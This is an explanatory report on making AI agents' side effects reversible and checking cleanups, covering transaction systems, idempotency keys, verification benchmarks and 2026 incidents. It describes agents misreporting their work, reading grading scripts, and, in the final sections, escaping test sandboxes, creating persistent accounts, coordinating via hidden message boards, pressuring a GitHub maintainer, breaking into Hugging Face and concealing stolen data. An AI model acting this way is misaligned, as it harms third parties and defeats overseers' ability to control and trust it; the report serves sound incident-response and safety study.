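3. Once all of an agent's calls have returned, the coordinating software seals its transaction. Nothing more can join it.
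4. The coordinating software keeps a frontier for each resource, a number that shows how far work on it has progressed. The reservation's frontier reaches 8 only when every transaction with a lower epoch that touches the reservation has finished.
5. Atomix commits a transaction with epoch $e$ once $\text{frontier}(r) \geq e$ for every resource $r$ that the transaction read or affected. It then releases the held emails.

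B therefore has to wait for A. If A has changed the reservation since B read it, Atomix aborts B's transaction, discards the email and lets B try again with current information. An agent working on another hotel doesn't have to wait for either of them.

Mohammadi and colleagues ran retail customer-service tasks with a 30% chance of a fault at each tool call. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks cleanly, while compensation alone and five other methods completed between 0% and 7%. Replaying from a checkpoint did about as well as Atomix, at 53%.

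The two methods differed much more on irreversible effects. In 500 trials of each, the agent prepared an email that should not have gone out, for example because a later step failed.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 500 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| Replaying from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails in a matching set that should have gone out. Two older methods also blocked every bad email, but they needed 30 to 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The last row shows how much the results depend on the labels. Atomix also intercepts only the calls that pass through its wrappers, so a script that contacts a mail server directly could bypass it.

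A transaction with several irreversible effects can still stop halfway. If the mail server fails after 23 of the 40 emails, Atomix can record which ones went out but can't retrieve them. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that only the outside services could solve this problem, by supporting a shared commit procedure.

For the company with the customer records, Atomix would have released all 40 emails because the migration would have succeeded. Atomix checks whether the work is complete and current, but the user has to add any check of whether the emails should be sent.

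### Cordon's check of the whole task

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, build such a check into the software. Cordon handles a task in three stages:

1. **Prepare.** The agent edits a separate copy of the files, and its outgoing messages and requests go into an outbox. Cordon records which results the agent used to produce later ones.
2. **Validate.** Cordon checks the whole task against what the user wants, what the agent has authority to do, and the company's policies. It may ask a person for approval.
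3. **Commit or abort.** Cordon applies the file changes and releases the outbox, or it discards both.

Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message for the staff chat. Each step is reasonable on its own, and a filter that looks for the exact key may miss it in a reworded summary. Cordon can trace the message back through the summary to the logs and stop it.

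The researchers built 45 risky workflows, including hidden changes to security settings and mass deletions. Cordon stopped all 45 before any harm became irreversible. Safeguards modelled on existing products stopped 14, noticed five more too late, and missed 26. The researchers designed the workflows around the weaknesses Cordon addresses, so its perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Still, Cordon didn't noticeably reduce success on two sets of ordinary tasks, which suggests it doesn't simply block everything.

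Cordon also discards unwanted file changes more thoroughly than some common Git commands. In 15 trials, it left no differences, and the task could continue every time. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences, mostly because it ignores files that Git isn't tracking, and the task could never continue. But Cordon can't roll back changes made by tools whose effects it can't observe. It either blocks such tools or records that they did something it can't reverse.

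A single task may need several of these methods. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes attaching one identifier to a task in every system it touches. To abort the task, the coordinating software would restore a snapshot in systems that keep old versions and run a compensating action in those that don't. The paper leaves open when to roll back a whole task and when to let the agent repair part of it.

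### The costs of waiting

Holding an effect delays it. In Cordon's tests, the average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds when somebody approved every request. A busy employee would probably take much longer than six seconds to read a request. Some messages, such as an alert to the engineer on call, lose their value quickly.

Holding emails back also leaves the agent with less information, because it receives a notice that its email is in a queue instead of the customer's answer. The 40 emails asked customers to confirm their details. If the migration couldn't finish without those details, holding the emails until the end would stall it. The operator would have to split the task in two and approve the emails at the end of the first part.

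Circumstances can also change while an action is being held back. A customer may correct her address while the email asking for it is still in the queue. Atomix would detect the change only if the agent's tools had recorded that the agent read her address, and if the correction also went through Atomix.

Many services offer no draft or preview. If a hotel lets an agent hold a room for free and confirm later, the agent can secure the room before committing to the rest of the trip. If the hotel accepts only final bookings, the software can delay the request and risk losing the room to another guest, or it can book immediately and rely on cancellation, which has the same fees and uncertainties as a saga.

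### When nobody knows whether a request took effect

A saga depends on an accurate record of which steps succeeded. Suppose the request to the hotel in Cologne times out. The hotel may never have received it, or it may have booked the room but its reply was lost. If the software treats the step as failed, it cancels the other three bookings and may leave the traveller with a room in Cologne and no way to get there. If the agent tries again, it may book a second room.

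Programmers usually solve this with a reference number like the one in the earlier $500 invoice example, called an idempotency key. A service that accepts these keys carries out a request with a given key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents duplicate an action when something goes wrong. It covered 25,930 runs with nine models on six simulated services, including billing and email. Most of the services' operations didn't accept keys. In one comparison, Li retested four of the models after adding keys to every operation where a repeat could create a duplicate.

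| What happened to the request | Duplicates with few keys available | Duplicates with keys available throughout |
|---|---|---|
| It worked, but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% |
| It worked, but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| Half of a batch worked before a timeout | 25% | 0% |
| It worked 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

Better models help with the first row. The six strongest models in the study duplicated only 0.5% of requests whose replies got lost, because they checked before trying again. But they duplicated 56% of the delayed requests, because they checked, found nothing, and sent a second request while the first was still on its way.

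Li proves that checking whether a request took effect can't ensure that an agent finishes its task without creating a duplicate, unless there is a limit on the delay. Until a delayed request takes effect, every check gives the same result as it would if the request had vanished. An agent that always finishes the task must resend a vanished request, so it will also resend one that is only delayed and create a duplicate.

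Waiting works if the longest possible delay is short and known. When every delayed request arrived after 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs exactly right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour got only 84% right, and runs took 50 simulated minutes on average. With keys throughout and software that attached them automatically, 94% of runs were right, and the average run took a minute and a half.

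The models readily used keys when the services offered them, and none of the 432 delayed requests that an agent repeated with the original key caused a duplicate. The failures occurred when agents left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second. The operator's software can't reliably calculate the key from the request's text because, as Wang and colleagues note, a model may word its second attempt differently, which would produce a different key. Li suggests assigning one key to each intended action and overriding any new key that the model supplies.

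Compensations also need keys. If a refund times out and the software repeats it without a key, the customer may get two refunds. RAC carries the same risk because it repeats calls after temporary faults. In Li's tests, automatically repeating failed requests cut the share of runs with no missing or duplicate actions from 72% to 50%.

An operator can't rely on the agent to report these mistakes. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. To find a second charge, somebody has to check the billing service's records.

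### Could every tool ship with an undo?

RAC's field for a compensating tool suggests an appealing rule that anyone who publishes a tool for agents should also publish a way to undo what it does. The author of an email tool could try to follow this rule in several ways.

| Proposed undo | What it would do about the 40 emails |
|---|---|
| Recall the email | Fail for all 40, because the customers are outside the organisation |
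| Delete the email from the sent folder | Remove the company's copies and leave the customers' |
| Send a correction | Add 40 more emails and leave the first 40 in place |
| Cancel the email while it is in a queue | Work fully, but only for emails that haven't left |

The author could list any of these as the compensating tool. RAC would then mark each email as compensated if the call returned no error, even if the tool had only emptied the sent folder.

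After an email is delivered, a correction is the best choice, but the tool's author can't write it in advance because a customer who has already replied with her home address needs a different message from one who never opened the email. A model could write each correction, but that gives it another chance to make a mistake. Even if each correction has a 98% chance of reaching its customer, the chance that all 40 arrive is about 45%.

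Under STRATUS's rule, the agent would avoid the problem by not sending the emails. That would have suited this company, which never asked for them, but it would make a customer-service agent nearly useless. Irreversible tools like email are also common. In their draft labels, Waghmare and Sufi class more than half of the tools that change something as irreversible.

Tool authors could more realistically publish how long a user has to cancel an action, how the user can compensate for it afterwards, and what effects would remain. For the email tool, they would say that a user can cancel an email until it leaves the queue and can send a correction after that, but the recipient will still have the original. The company's software could then hold the 40 emails and ask an employee to review them together, which would probably take a minute or two because they all contain much the same request.

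## Checking that a cleanup is complete

After an administrator has reversed or compensated for everything she can, she still has to check whether any effects remain. Asking the agent, which may have done much of the cleanup itself, is the quickest way to check, but its report will omit any effect it overlooked.

### The agent's own report

Agents check their own work, and *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of those checks with a benchmark's official tests. The study covered ten agents on command-line tasks. For each run, the researchers found the point at which the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the machine's state at that point, and ran the official test on it.

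| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.5% |
| Wrong solutions in which the agent's checks found an error | 61.4% |
| Solutions that were wrong when a check showed an error | 92.7% |
| Solutions that were right when the checks showed no error | 51.5% |
| Detected errors that the agent then repaired | 49.4% |

When an agent reports a problem, there probably is one, but a report of no problem is only weak evidence that there is none. The 51.5% partly reflects how hard the tasks were, and it would be higher for tasks that agents usually get right the first time. Cleanup may not be one of those tasks, because the agent has to notice things that nobody told it about.

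A check can also succeed and be out of date a second later. *Incident-Arena* (2026) tested this with a database fault that an outside process brought back about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent declared the fault resolved, each time after a test write that had succeeded before the fault returned. Without the outside process, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs. The nightly job in the customer-records example could mislead an agent in the same way, because a check made between the job's runs would find nothing copying the records.

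Sometimes an agent's tools give it wrong information. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent whose command for stopping a background task reported success while the process kept running. The task's ID belonged to the wrapper program that had started the process, not to the process itself.

Agents also overstate what they have done. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the unfaithful claims (235) exaggerated the success of the task. In one case, an agent changing a database said all tasks were complete after two tests passed, although its code skipped some required indexes under certain conditions.

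Delegation makes it harder to check that a cleanup is complete. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on sub-agents' claims to users without verifying them. If the checking agent says it has deleted its copy of the customer records, the migration agent may repeat the claim without checking it.

### What an independent check involves

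An independent check takes its evidence from the systems that the agent changed. For the customer records, an administrator could proceed as follows:

1. **Compare states.** She compares the server's files, job tables, accounts and permissions with a copy from before the agent started, and looks for an explanation of every difference.
2. **List whatever can still act.** This includes running processes, scheduled jobs, access keys, tokens and sub-agents.
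3. **Query outside services.** The cloud provider can list the service account's keys, and the mail server can show which emails have left.
4. **Wait.** Once pending operations have finished, failed or been cancelled, she repeats the first three steps.

The comparison needs some judgment because it will also show the clerks' work, which she should keep. A perfect match doesn't prove that the cleanup went well. The SQLite test described earlier produced one even though the undo had deleted somebody else's row.

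Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, show how much the method of checking matters. They asked agents to delete a file from every site of a live storage network, where changes take time to spread. A program outside the agent's session checked the network every three seconds for 30 seconds. It accepted the deletion only if the file's path was gone and no site still held data under the file's internal identifier, which the researchers had saved beforehand.

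In 16 of the 56 runs, the deletion did not meet this standard by the deadline. The researchers then worked out how many of the 16 they would have accepted on other evidence.

| Evidence for the deletion | Failed deletions accepted |
|---|---|
| The agent's report | 12 of 16 |
| No errors from the service | 11 of 16 |
| One look at the network when the agent reported | 9 of 16 |
| A language model's reading of the agent's log | 0 of 16 |

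The language model's perfect score is misleading because it also accepted none of the 40 successful deletions. Some of the 16 failures may only have been late, since a file that disappeared after 35 seconds still missed the deadline. But an administrator relying on the agent's report would have accepted most of the 16 without knowing whether the file was gone. Whenever an agent wrongly reported success, it had looked at the network after deleting the file.

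In another set of runs, the program withheld the completion report until it had confirmed the deletion. If necessary, it waited longer or had the agent try again. All 50 runs ended with a confirmed deletion, and later observations contradicted none of them. Monitoring 100 tasks at once used only about a third of one processor core.

The program was looking for a known file. The same approach would work well for checking the access key, which has an ID, but it would help less with the sub-agent's copy of the records, because nobody knows where that copy is.

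### InfraBench

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents leave computer systems in good order after a repair. The 12 tasks included restoring power to a server, recovering a damaged database and setting up a storage system. Each of the 18 agent configurations combined a language model with a command-line tool that runs it. Each configuration had three attempts at every task, with full administrator rights and usually 30 minutes. After each attempt, the researchers ran checks that the agent was not supposed to see. They sorted many of these checks into three groups.

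| What the checks looked for | Passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Functional repair:** the service works and its data are consistent | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
| **Durability:** the repair survives a restart or a reapplied configuration | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
| **Cleanup:** no leftovers of the incident, the deployment or old settings remain | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |

Only two of the 12 tasks supplied the cleanup checks, and their results were very different. One task came from a real incident at a university computing centre. A rebuilt server no longer matched its entry in a registry, which blocked users' requests. The agent had to restore trust between the systems, get the dependent services working and close the incident. Strong attempts passed 14 of the 15 checks but left a marker that showed the incident as still open. The agent removed the marker in only one of 54 attempts.

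The other task involved a job scheduler whose settings had drifted from the intended ones. Its 432 cleanup checks covered leftover packaging and incorrect limits, and agents passed 188 of them (44%). The headline figure mostly reflects this task, which supplied eight of every nine cleanup checks. If the two tasks had equal weight, the overall pass rate would be about 23%.

The 38.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents clean up in general. The three rates also come from different mixes of tasks, so they don't track the same repairs from one stage to the next. The incident marker and the incorrect limits were there before the agent started, so the checks partly measure whether it finished the job rather than whether it removed its own traces.

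Still, every one of the 18 configurations missed some cleanup in at least one attempt. The strongest, Claude Code with Fable 5, completed 78% of its attempts perfectly. Gao and colleagues attribute the misses to agents stopping when they see a sign of success, without looking for what remains. A company that wants a cleanup should probably ask for it as a separate task, with its own checks.

InfraBench also recorded two problems that can affect the check itself. In the database task, opening the damaged database could discard the log needed to recover it, and 13 of the 18 configurations made a mistake of this kind. It is therefore safer to inspect a copy where possible. The second problem is that some agents looked for the checks, and an agent that can read the checks can satisfy them without doing the rest of the work. Of 27 commands that a language model flagged as risky, 22 probed the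 testing system, and one configuration ran the grading script and read its results.

### Changes that arrive after the check

Agent evaluations have a similar problem to cleanups, since somebody has to decide when a run is over. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, set two conditions:

- **Outcome finality:** no later event can change the result.
- **Cross-unit separation:** no run can change the starting conditions or the outcome of another run.

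Meeting one condition doesn't ensure the other. If an evaluator waits for a delayed write to finish, the result is final, but the next run may find the written value. If each run has its own storage, the next run won't find that value, but the first run's write may still be pending.

Casheekar and Tangirala demonstrated both failures by replaying fixed tool calls against a small local service, without a language model. The service acknowledged each write at once but applied it up to a quarter of a second later. When they scored the writes on acknowledgement, they recorded all 150 delayed writes as failures, although every one later succeeded. When they waited for the writes to finish, they scored all 150 correctly. Checking a cleanup too early would cause the opposite error, because the system would look clean until the delayed write arrived.

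For the second condition, they replayed runs in pairs. The first run scheduled a write, and the second started a new task on the same service. In 150 of 200 pairs, the first run's write changed the value used to score the second. The other 50 pairs had no delay, so the second run's setup overwrote the first run's value. Separate storage for each run prevented the problem in all 200 pairs. Resetting the service also worked, but they had to wait for the pending write to finish before restoring the old value and checking it. An administrator who restores the customer database while the copying process is still running may find new records in it a minute later.

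The researchers chose the delays and the shared service, so the counts show how the failures happen but not how common they are. Carry-over between runs does occur in practice. In cyber tests at the UK AI Security Institute, later runs found and used what an earlier agent had left behind. *SWE-Residual* (2026) benchmarks carry-over by starting agents from 198 states that earlier agents left, some of which include running processes.

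Casheekar and Tangirala also reviewed the public documentation of ten agent benchmarks, including OSWorld and SWE-bench.

| What the documentation covers | Fully | Partly | Not at all | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting the environment, or keeping it on purpose | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| What happens to unfinished work | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Evidence for counting runs separately | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

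Most of the ten benchmarks reviewed have documentation that describes how the environment is reset, but few document whether background processes have ended before scoring. Only one reviewer classified the documentation, the benchmarks aren't a random sample, and some may have safeguards that their documentation leaves out.

### An open-effects record for the customer records

Casheekar and Tangirala propose an open-effects record to track what is still unfinished. It has an entry for each open effect and for anything else that could reach another run. Each entry needs a handle, such as a process number or job ID, so that an evaluator can query the system directly.

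Suppose that at 5 p.m. an administrator kills the agent's process and starts such a record. Every entry would begin with the run's ID, `migration-17`, and the point in the agent's log where the effect began. The rest might look like this:

| Effect and where it lives | Handle | Status | What could still happen | Who else could encounter it | What would close the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying process (server) | Process number and start time | Pending | It copies more records | Users of the new database | The process list no longer contains it |
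| Nightly job (server) | Its line in the job table | Persistent | It starts another copy at 2 a.m. | Later runs on the server | The line is gone, and nothing starts at 2 a.m. |
| Service account (cloud provider) | Account ID | Persistent | Somebody issues it a new key | Any program that may use it | The provider no longer lists it |
| Access key (cloud provider) | Key ID | Persistent | A program uses it to open the database | Anyone with a copy of the file | The provider no longer lists it, and credentials issued from it have expired |
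| Sub-agent (its own machine) | Session ID | Unknown | It saves or sends more records | Agents and services it works with | Its machine shows that the session has ended |
| Sub-agent's copy of the records (location unknown) | None | Unknown | Somebody reads or copies it | Anyone who can open the storage | Somebody finds and deletes every copy |
| 40 emails (mail server) | Message IDs | 38 delivered, two in the queue | The last two go out, and customers act on the rest | The recipients | For the last two, cancellation; for the rest, nothing the company can do |

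The administrator would add the time and result of each check as she made it. For anything she couldn't resolve, she would note how she had dealt with it as well as marking it "unresolved", since the label alone doesn't change the item's status. For example, she might treat the sub-agent's copy as a possible data leak.

She can also use the record to work out when to check again. At 6 p.m. she can confirm that she has removed the nightly job from the table, but she must wait until after 2 a.m. to confirm that no second job does the same thing.

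The record's completeness depends on what writes to it. If only the software around the agent's tools does, the copying process will be missing. Casheekar and Tangirala warn that effects may still be open even when the record is empty.

### Three benchmarks for unwanted changes

Some benchmarks test directly whether an agent changed something it shouldn't have. They use different kinds of evidence, so each can miss changes that another would catch.

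SABench, the office benchmark from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, checks the record of tool calls against its list of authorised changes, so it would catch a change that the agent later reversed. In about half the runs it flagged, someone outside the organisation could see an unauthorised change. SABench doesn't check what the agent reads, so it wouldn't flag an agent that searched through private emails without changing any.

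People don't always agree on what counts as authorised. Three annotators judged whether 106 changes were authorised, without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. They reached no clear majority on 28, and their majority verdict matched the benchmark's on 72 of the other 78.

*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that checks the final state of the machine. Each of its 150 coding tasks has one test for the requested result and another for one particular harm. In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another, without adding them twice if the script runs again. The agent's script empties the first file after copying it, which meets the request but destroys a file that the user never asked it to change.

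Four strong agents, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95.1% of the tasks on average, but only 37.0% without causing the harm being tested for. These tasks are not typical, because the researchers had reworded ordinary tasks until a weaker agent completed them harmfully, then kept the 150 that language models judged to be the best quality. However, the agents may have caused other harms, since each test looks for only one kind. The tests would also miss a permission that an agent widened and later restored.

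*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) compares the state of a Windows computer before and after each run. Its 28 workflows use older business and medical software, which agents operate through the screen as a person would. Depending on the task, the benchmark compares files, database rows or the state of an application. It then sorts each run by whether the agent reported success and whether the final state was acceptable. The table gives the results for three of the six agents, which tried each workflow once with expert-written instructions.

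| Agent | Success, state correct | Failure, state unharmed | Reported success, state or answer wrong | Failure, unwanted changes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6% | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9% | 21.4% | 28.6% | 7.1% |

GPT-5.4 did no damage, but it completed only one workflow. Claude Opus 4.6 was much more useful, but it left something wrong in three runs and reported all three as successes. Those are the worst cases for a cleanup because nobody has a reason to check them. In one run, an agent added a patient to a dental practice's database and returned a plausible record, but the database contained the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890.

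SABench's list of unauthorised changes would not have included that error, because the list covers only which fields an agent changed, not whether it entered the right values. The separate test of the user's goal might have caught the error. The next table compares the three methods on other kinds of change.

| Unwanted change | SABench | VeriHarm-Bench | LegacyWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that nobody anticipated | Yes, if the agent used a tool to make it | Only by luck | Yes, in the files and data it monitors |
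| One that the agent later reversed | Yes | No | No |
| One made by a script | No | Yes, if it is the harm that the test covers | Yes, in the files and data it monitors |
| One that takes effect after the run | No | No | No |

An administrator could compare the states before and after, then check the log of tool calls for changes that were made and reversed in between. Neither method covers delayed changes, so she would still have to wait and check again.

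### Estimating what nobody found

Even after all these checks, there may be effects that appear in no log. If an investigator has two separate logs, she can estimate how many. Suppose one log contains 40 of the agent's effects, the other contains 50, and 36 appear in both. Together, the logs contain

$$40 + 50 - 36 = 54$$

different effects. The second log caught 36 of the 40 effects in the first, or 90%. If it also caught 90% of all the agent's effects, then its 50 entries are 90% of the total, which gives

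$$\hat{N} = \frac{40 \times 50}{36} \approx 56$$

So about two effects are probably missing from both logs. The estimate gives the investigator a reason to keep looking, though it doesn't identify the missing effects.

This method is called capture-recapture because biologists first used it to count wild animals. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) notes that US statisticians applied it to the 1950 census to estimate how far off the count was. According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), quality inspectors can also use it when two of them have recorded which defects they both found.

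The calculation assumes that the investigator can match entries between the logs without mistakes, that all effects are about equally likely to appear in a log, and that appearing in one log doesn't make an effect more likely to appear in the other. The last assumption is easy to violate. In a medical example from *On the estimation of population size* (2017), people who test positive for hepatitis A are more likely to go to hospital, so the same patients tend to appear in both the laboratory's and the hospital's records. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

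Two logs of an agent's work have the same weakness if both miss the same kind of change. Suppose both logs come from the company's server, and the agent also made 20 changes through a supplier's website that neither log could record. The three counts stay the same, so the estimate is still 56, but the real total is about 76.

The blind spot doesn't have to be complete. Suppose an agent has 100 effects, of which 50 are easy to detect and 50 are hard. Each log independently catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average, each contains 50 effects and they share 41, so the estimate is

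$$\frac{50 \times 50}{41} \approx 61$$

which misses 39 of the 100. The logs agree so well mainly because both are good at catching the same easy effects.

The investigator can't tell from the counts whether the two logs are independent. The logs provide only three numbers (the effects in both, in the first only, and in the second only), and estimating how many effects both logs missed uses all three, so none is left to test independence. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) explains, in a study of deaths in Gaza, that any such estimate has to extrapolate from the cases on the lists to those on none of them. With a third log, the investigator could estimate some of the dependence, but not the number of effects that none of the three can record.

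The estimate can also be too high. A tool log may record "ran `copy.sh`" where a kernel log records "process 4312 wrote an export file", and the investigator may not recognize these as the same effect. If the investigator matches only 30 of the 36 shared effects, the estimate rises from 56 to 67. If one log covers only the server and the other only the cloud account, they share no effects and the formula divides by zero.

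It therefore makes sense to estimate separately for each kind of effect, such as files, accounts and messages, and only where both logs could have recorded it. The administrator can find some of the blind spots by making a harmless change of each kind, such as creating a test account or sending herself an email, and checking whether it appears in either log.

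## What investigators could trace in the incidents of 2026

The administrator in the customer-records example knows the agent's task and roughly where it worked. In 2026, investigators at several organisations had to reconstruct what agents had done without knowing how much there was to find. Most of the incidents began in cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into a practice target so researchers can measure its abilities. The agents went beyond the practice targets and left accounts, files and messages on other people's systems.

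### Accounts left on GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In July, AISI ran one challenge 122 times with seven models, allowing internet access and switching off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

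In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI had isolated the agents from the rest of its own systems, but every run could reach GitHub. Resetting the test machines between runs would not have removed the accounts.

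On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the proposed code. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Finding the remaining actions took hours and days longer, because staff had to review all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading. AISI had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran, so the discovery depended on one agent producing unusual traffic.

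AISI could stop the agents by itself, but it worked with GitHub to remove what they had left there and to notify the users they had contacted. It has also contacted other affected parties. The transcripts were valuable because, after somebody challenged it, the agent had edited its earlier public activity to look harmless. The final GitHub pages alone could easily have misled an investigator.

AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. It can't directly see what every recipient did with the messages and files, though it knows that one member of the public opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment. It is still auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

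### OpenAI's first cleanup

OpenAI's incident was much larger. The company's test agents worked in sandboxes and installed software packages from an internal service called Artifactory. Many of them shared the same credential for it. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent first wrote a file there on 20 April. In May, agents with separate tasks began leaving notes for one another in the service, often to ask for files they couldn't reach.

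An internal team at OpenAI observed the notes, and some forbidden internet access, around 26 May. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an evaluation that was using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service. The next day, responders found a persistent user account that agents had created, unauthorised repositories, plugins that could run commands, and changed settings. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt service was running by 6 July, and new test runs no longer received the shared credential.

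Evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the following afternoon, agents had started a new message board on the rebuilt service, using a different feature that required only the permissions for installing packages.

An administrator looking for remnants of the old message board on 7 July might have found none, because the new board didn't depend on them. The leaders of the response didn't know about the message board or why it mattered, according to OpenAI, so they repaired a compromised server, which was only part of the problem.

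Rebuilding the server also couldn't change what the models had learned. The internal research model behind most of the later activity had trained while the earlier board existed. OpenAI found that training had sometimes reinforced improvised communication between agents, and thinks this probably made a message board a more obvious idea. The agents' activity may therefore have changed a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. OpenAI stopped training and running the model and its derivatives on 25 July.

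### One intrusion, two investigations

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, apparently to find ways to cheat on their evaluation. They ran code on 41 of its production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system but could not identify the model. The company had already closed the vulnerability, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Commercial models had blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

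Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, a later replay of the events, covers 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to an extract in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, these are the actions the company could recover, and they came from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. Without those logs, the company would presumably have had to rely much more on its own servers' records.

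Even with a log of this size, the automated analysis initially found only about a quarter of the data the agents had taken, according to 凤凰网科技's *揭秘AI入侵Hugging Face全过程* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays TechCrunch. Researchers found the rest after they worked out how the agents had disguised it. The agents had also placed copies of their software on 11 servers, so shutting down one copy did not stop the others.

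OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about its own systems led OpenAI to start a separate investigation. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored at another company, which the technical report calls Organization 1, and asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

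Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package service. These details connected the two sets of records, as a request number can connect a company's log to its cloud provider's. The connection was made a week after the intrusion ended, although OpenAI had the agents' transcripts throughout.

### OpenAI's second cleanup

The alert on 19 July concerned new activity inside OpenAI. In a separate evaluation that day, agents based on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service. They used it to regain administrator access. Revoking their current credentials would not have kept them out, because the agents could create new ones.

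In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six pods (groups of running containers) that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also began to rebuild the affected cluster, database and storage, which can remove even changes that nobody has listed.

OpenAI's own timeline suggests that its list of the agents' changes had gaps. At 17:11 UTC on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began to stop the runs, pods and storage volumes that agents had created were deleted. The timeline doesn't identify who or what deleted them. If the agents did, a comparison of the system before and after could have missed those pods. By 23 July, OpenAI had also reported shutting down all work involving the internal model's family, but it later found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

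Several outside companies were involved:

| Company | What the agents did | How it was involved in the response |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Broke into production systems and copied private data | Repaired its own systems; helped to connect the two investigations |
| Organization 1 | Used a customer's account to store files, credentials and attack material | Hosted public files that OpenAI arranged to preserve and remove |
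| Modal, a cloud provider | Took over a customer's application and used it as a base | Confirmed that its own platform was not compromised |
| JFrog, Artifactory's developer | Exploited unknown flaws in the software | Reproduced the flaws with OpenAI and validated the repairs |

The files at Organization 1 contained the credentials that connected the investigations, so it was important to preserve them before removing them. But this also created another copy of the credentials. Hugging Face could revoke those credentials, but it could not take back the source code that the agents had copied.

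### How complete were OpenAI's records?

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI research organisations, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

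Individual messages were hard to attribute. Before the rebuild, a login with the shared credential didn't show which agent had made a request, and afterwards agents could use parts of the service without logging in. Neither OpenAI nor METR estimates how much time this added. To check authorship, METR took 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one.

Agents also signed messages with names they had chosen, but the names could mislead a reader. "PHASEONE" was part of the names of two agents that had the same task, but METR at first took it for a stage of a shared project.

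| Measure of completeness | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Agents' unsanctioned messages within the package service that were on the main board | At least 95% (OpenAI's estimate) |
| Activity on that board by agents whose transcripts METR had | Well over 95% |
| Activity on that board that appears in those transcripts | A bit over 90% |
| Transcripts in which an agent had falsified something | About 7% |

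These are good figures for an incident of this size. Still, if the sample of 100 is representative, several thousand of the 70,000 messages and files have no matching action in the transcripts. Many transcripts were missing small parts, often because a container had restarted. The first row also doesn't cover the files that agents exchanged through outside services.

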